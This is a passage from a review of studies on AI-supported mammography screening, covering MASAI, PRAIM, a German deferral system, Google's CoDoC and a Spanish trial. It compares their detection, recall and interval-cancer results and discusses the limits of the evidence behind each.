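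Researchers have routed mammograms in three main ways. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

A German breast cancer screening system labels the examinations it is confident are normal, and warns the radiologist if they judge an examination normal that it rates highly suspicious. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on past examinations in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) then studied it in routine use in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*,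 known as PRAIM.

Google's CoDoC uses past decisions to learn when to rely on a model or a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*.

The table gives the main results, with the AI-supported figure first in each pair.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | German system, past data | CoDoC, UK data |
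|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Randomised trial | Observation of routine use | Replay of past examinations | Replay of past examinations |
| Size | 105,915 women | 461,818 women | 82,851 examinations, 2,793 with cancer | 25,856 women, 414 with cancer |
| Compared with | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | One radiologist | Two radiologists and an arbitrator if needed |
| Cancers detected | 6.4 v 5.0 per 1,000 | 6.7 v 5.7 per 1,000, adjusted | 89.8% v 87.2% of cancers found at screening | 68.3% v 67.6% of cancers found within 39 months |
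| Recalls or false alarms | Recalls 2.2% v 2.0%, first 80,033 women | Recalls 3.7% v 3.8%, adjusted | False alarms 5.7% v 6.6% | Recalls 4.1% v 4.8% |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 v 1.76 per 1,000 | Not reported | Excluded | Included in the 414 |
| Reading work | 44% less | Same number of readings, less time on normals | 63% of examinations automated | 66% less |

Averaging results from studies designed to answer different questions would make little sense. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two prospective studies of other designs and got a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55), but it advises against using that figure for this reason.

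### Why interval cancers are better evidence than detections

Cancer detection rates have risen in most places that tried AI support. In Denmark's national programme, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But a detection rate leaves out cancers that screening missed and includes tumours that would never have caused harm.

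The worry about harmless tumours is mainly about ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form of cancer that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In PRAIM, DCIS made up 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. According to the figures in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the AI group had 41 more cancers than the control group among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, and 22 of the 41 were in situ.

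An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The software plays no part in that diagnosis, so flagging harmless tumours can't inflate the count. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer.

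However, not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of cases. If the Swedish cancers were similar, even perfect reading would have prevented fewer than a third of them. Better routing could not prevent more without another kind of scan or more frequent screening.

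### MASAI: risk scores that assign a second reader

In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations with a score from 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Because a radiologist still read every mammogram, the model never cleared anyone alone, and its automated miss rate was zero by design. The trial therefore tests how to choose which examinations get a second reading, which is a smaller step than letting a model clear patients by itself.

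The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just inside that margin. This is good evidence that cutting the reading work by 44% did not greatly increase the rate of interval cancers, but only weak evidence that screening missed fewer cancers, although Lund University put "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. A trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

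Sensitivity rose from 73.8% in the control group to 80.5% in the AI group, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.031). Gommers and colleagues found the same specificity, 98.5%, in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so extra detections raise it even if they prevent no interval cancers. If the AI group had had interval cancers at the control group's rate, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

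Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between that screening and the next. The rest of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, or ones that would never have caused symptoms. Results from the next screening round should help show which. Lång told AuntMinnie, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that those results were still to come, along with a review of the missed cancers and an analysis by risk score.

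The results by subtype point in a good direction but involve small numbers:

| Interval cancers | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Large (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| More aggressive subtypes (not luminal A) | 43 | 59 |

Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Even the largest relative difference, 43 versus 59, would arise by chance about one time in nine if the groups were alike. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. It held for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ.

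The missing analysis by risk score matters because the cases that most need a second reading may not get one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the software version that MASAI used to past Norwegian examinations. The software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had missed would have gone to a single reader. Many of these cancers were probably invisible at screening, but the figures fit the pattern of confident errors described earlier.

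The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the images. A single reader who sees a marked lesion may do as well as two readers without marks, in which case the risk scores contributed little to the detection gain. The trial was also limited to one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, according to ecancer. The researchers do not support replacing radiologists.

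### Confident normals and a safety net

The German system sets two thresholds on the model's score. In the main version, engineers chose the lower one so that 97% of cancers in a validation dataset scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy examinations scored below it. The model labels examinations scoring below the lower threshold normal and flags those above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest.

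On the larger test dataset, the model alone was worse than the average radiologist. It found 84.6% of the cancers with a specificity of 91.3%, against 87.2% and 93.4% for the radiologist. Together they reached 89.8% and 94.3%. This is the central promise of deferral, since a weaker decision-maker improved the whole by deciding only the cases it was good at. The thresholds also let a programme choose what to gain:

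| Cancers above lower threshold | Healthy examinations below upper threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Automated as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 97% | 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| 99% | 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

In the first row, the system automates nearly three-quarters of the examinations and cuts false alarms by more than a third, but finds no more cancers than a radiologist alone.

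Sensitivity rose for both invasive cancers and cancers in situ, and Leibig and colleagues found no significant fall in any subgroup by breast density, lesion size or type of finding. Screening had found all these cancers, however. The model could therefore get credit for a cancer that only one radiologist caught, but cancers that both missed did not affect its score, whether it flagged or cleared them. For the replay, Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal label and every warning. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

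### What happened in routine use

In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination, and an examination was counted in the AI group if at least one of them chose to use the AI viewer. The radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others, so the groups were not comparable.

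Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to deal with this. They gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the pair of readers and the model's tag. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. After adjustment, the gain in detection was more than twice as large, and the AI group's recall rate was slightly lower than the other group's. Simulations and several alternative analyses supported the method, but PRAIM's conclusions depend on its statistical model, unlike those of a randomised trial.

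Most of the gain seems to have come from the model's warnings about cases it confidently rated as suspicious. The uncertain cases went to the same radiologists as before. The model rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group highly suspicious, and radiologists initially read 2,233 of them as normal. After seeing the warning, they changed their minds about 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second reader might have caught some.

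Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, whereas the replay had assumed they would reject none. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose warnings were rejected had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out using two to three years of follow-up.

Detection rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup by age, breast density and screening round. But detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, whose cells look the most abnormal, was 29% lower in the AI group (confidence interval 1% to 48% lower). This may be a chance result among many comparisons. It may also reflect remaining selection bias, if radiologists switched to their usual software for the most obvious cancers. Follow-up studies should check this result.

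### Cancers among the examinations labelled normal

The model tagged 154,891 examinations in PRAIM's AI group as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. If no one had read these examinations, the programme would have missed those 20 cancers, or 1.2% of the 1,679 detected in the group. When Eisemann and colleagues simulated that policy, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower.

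Finding each of the 20 cancers took about 15,500 readings and 95 recalls. At an average of 39 seconds each, the readings took roughly 170 hours of radiologists' time per cancer. A programme with limited radiologist time might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

The 20 cancers are a minimum, though, because both radiologists could have missed others. If interval cancers were as common as in MASAI's control group, about 460 would follow the examinations in PRAIM's AI group. If only 5% of those examinations had been tagged normal, that would be about 23 cancers, more than the 20 already counted. The automated miss rate therefore depends heavily on the interval cancers, which PRAIM has not reported.

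The control group's results are also a reason for caution, because radiologists there found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the model had tagged normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain the gap, since radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning. But they recalled slightly more of the women whose examinations were tagged normal than the control group's radiologists did (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they accepted the tags without checking. With so few cancers, chance or differences between radiologists could account for much of the gap.

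A prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women went further and let the software clear low-risk examinations with no human reading, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this approach with standard double reading, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Reading work fell by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammography. Detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

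The Spanish study comes closest to deferral as the term is used here. Allegretto does not report interval cancers or results by cancer subtype, so it doesn't show how many cancers were among the examinations the software cleared.

### CoDoC: a learned rule

CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns only when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, it needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate how often each score occurs among patients with and without the disease, separately for cases the clinician flagged and cases the clinician did not flag. It then calculates whether the model or the clinician would add more to a weighted combination of sensitivity and specificity at each score, and it defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician would add more.

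The estimates are smoothed curves rather than raw counts. With few positive cases, many pairs of thresholds give the same result on the training data, and smoothing helps choose one that will work on new patients.

The British test data have an advantage over the German replay because they include interval cancers. The programme screens women every three years, and the data count any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months. Including interval cancers is why two radiologists reach a sensitivity of only 67.6% on these data.

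The setting in the table above mainly reduces work and false alarms. The abstract gives a 25% drop in false alarms, but the reported specificities, 96.1% and 96.9%, imply about 20%. Another setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% and lowered specificity to 95.1%. Among the 25,856 women, that means about 14 more cancers found and 250 more false alarms, or about 18 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the running example, this would be a good trade.

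Even a large dataset can provide little evidence about rare cases. On an American test set, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% while cutting recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000 examinations. But the 7,074 examinations included only about 30 cancers, so this sensitivity corresponds to one missed cancer, and a second miss would have lowered it to 93.3%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also looked at age and breast density. In women over 70, the diagnostic model raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it deferred more examinations in this group and recovered much of the loss, though it did not beat the radiologists. The main subgroup analysis does not cover types of cancer. The overall sensitivity combines cancers that the model cleared with those that clinicians missed, so it does not show how often the automated decisions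 missed cancer.

By contrast, deferral had mixed results on chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial models on data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, where X-rays are used to decide who gets a laboratory test. Deferral improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the models but added nothing for the two strongest. To find out why, the researchers let the rule defer in up to ten ranges of scores and trained it directly on the test data, which gives the best result any rule based on those scores could achieve. Even that result was hardly better than the model alone, so sending cases to radiologists would have taken up their time for almost no gain.

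Both CoDoC and the German replay use decisions that radiologists made in their ordinary work. The results depend on the assumption that they would have made the same decisions on a queue of deferred cases, but research on rare targets gives reason to doubt this. Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's medical settings as hypothetical.

### Which of the five views these studies test

None of the systems strictly follows one approach. MASAI resembles the cost-based approach because it gives the riskiest tenth of examinations the most attention, but its rule uses a score from 1 to 10 rather than a calibrated probability and has no explicit cost for a missed cancer. The German system has an error limit for each class, which in its main version is 3% of cancers and 2% of healthy examinations. But the engineers chose the limits that gave the best combined result on validation data, rather than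 setting them in advance.

CoDoC is a form of learning to defer. If it weighted sensitivity and specificity equally, it would also minimise balanced error for the whole system, including the clinicians' mistakes.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared their learned rule with a direct search for two thresholds, the method behind the German system. The two gave nearly identical results on the large British and Bangladeshi datasets, and the learned rule did better on the small American one. The choice between these methods may matter little when examples are plentiful and the rule uses only the model's score. No study randomly assigned patients to different deferral rules or compared explicit costs with error limits. None trained a system to equalise errors across types of cancer, which is where advocates of balanced error would expect the largest benefit.

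The sceptics' main question is how well people read a queue that contains only deferred cases. That also remains largely unanswered, because radiologists in MASAI and PRAIM read every examination. In the Spanish study, removing the low-risk examinations would have made cancer almost three times as common among the rest. Detection and recalls both rose by about 15%, as the prevalence effect would predict. But the radiologists also had AI support, so the study doesn't show how much of the rise came from the queue and how much from the software's advice.
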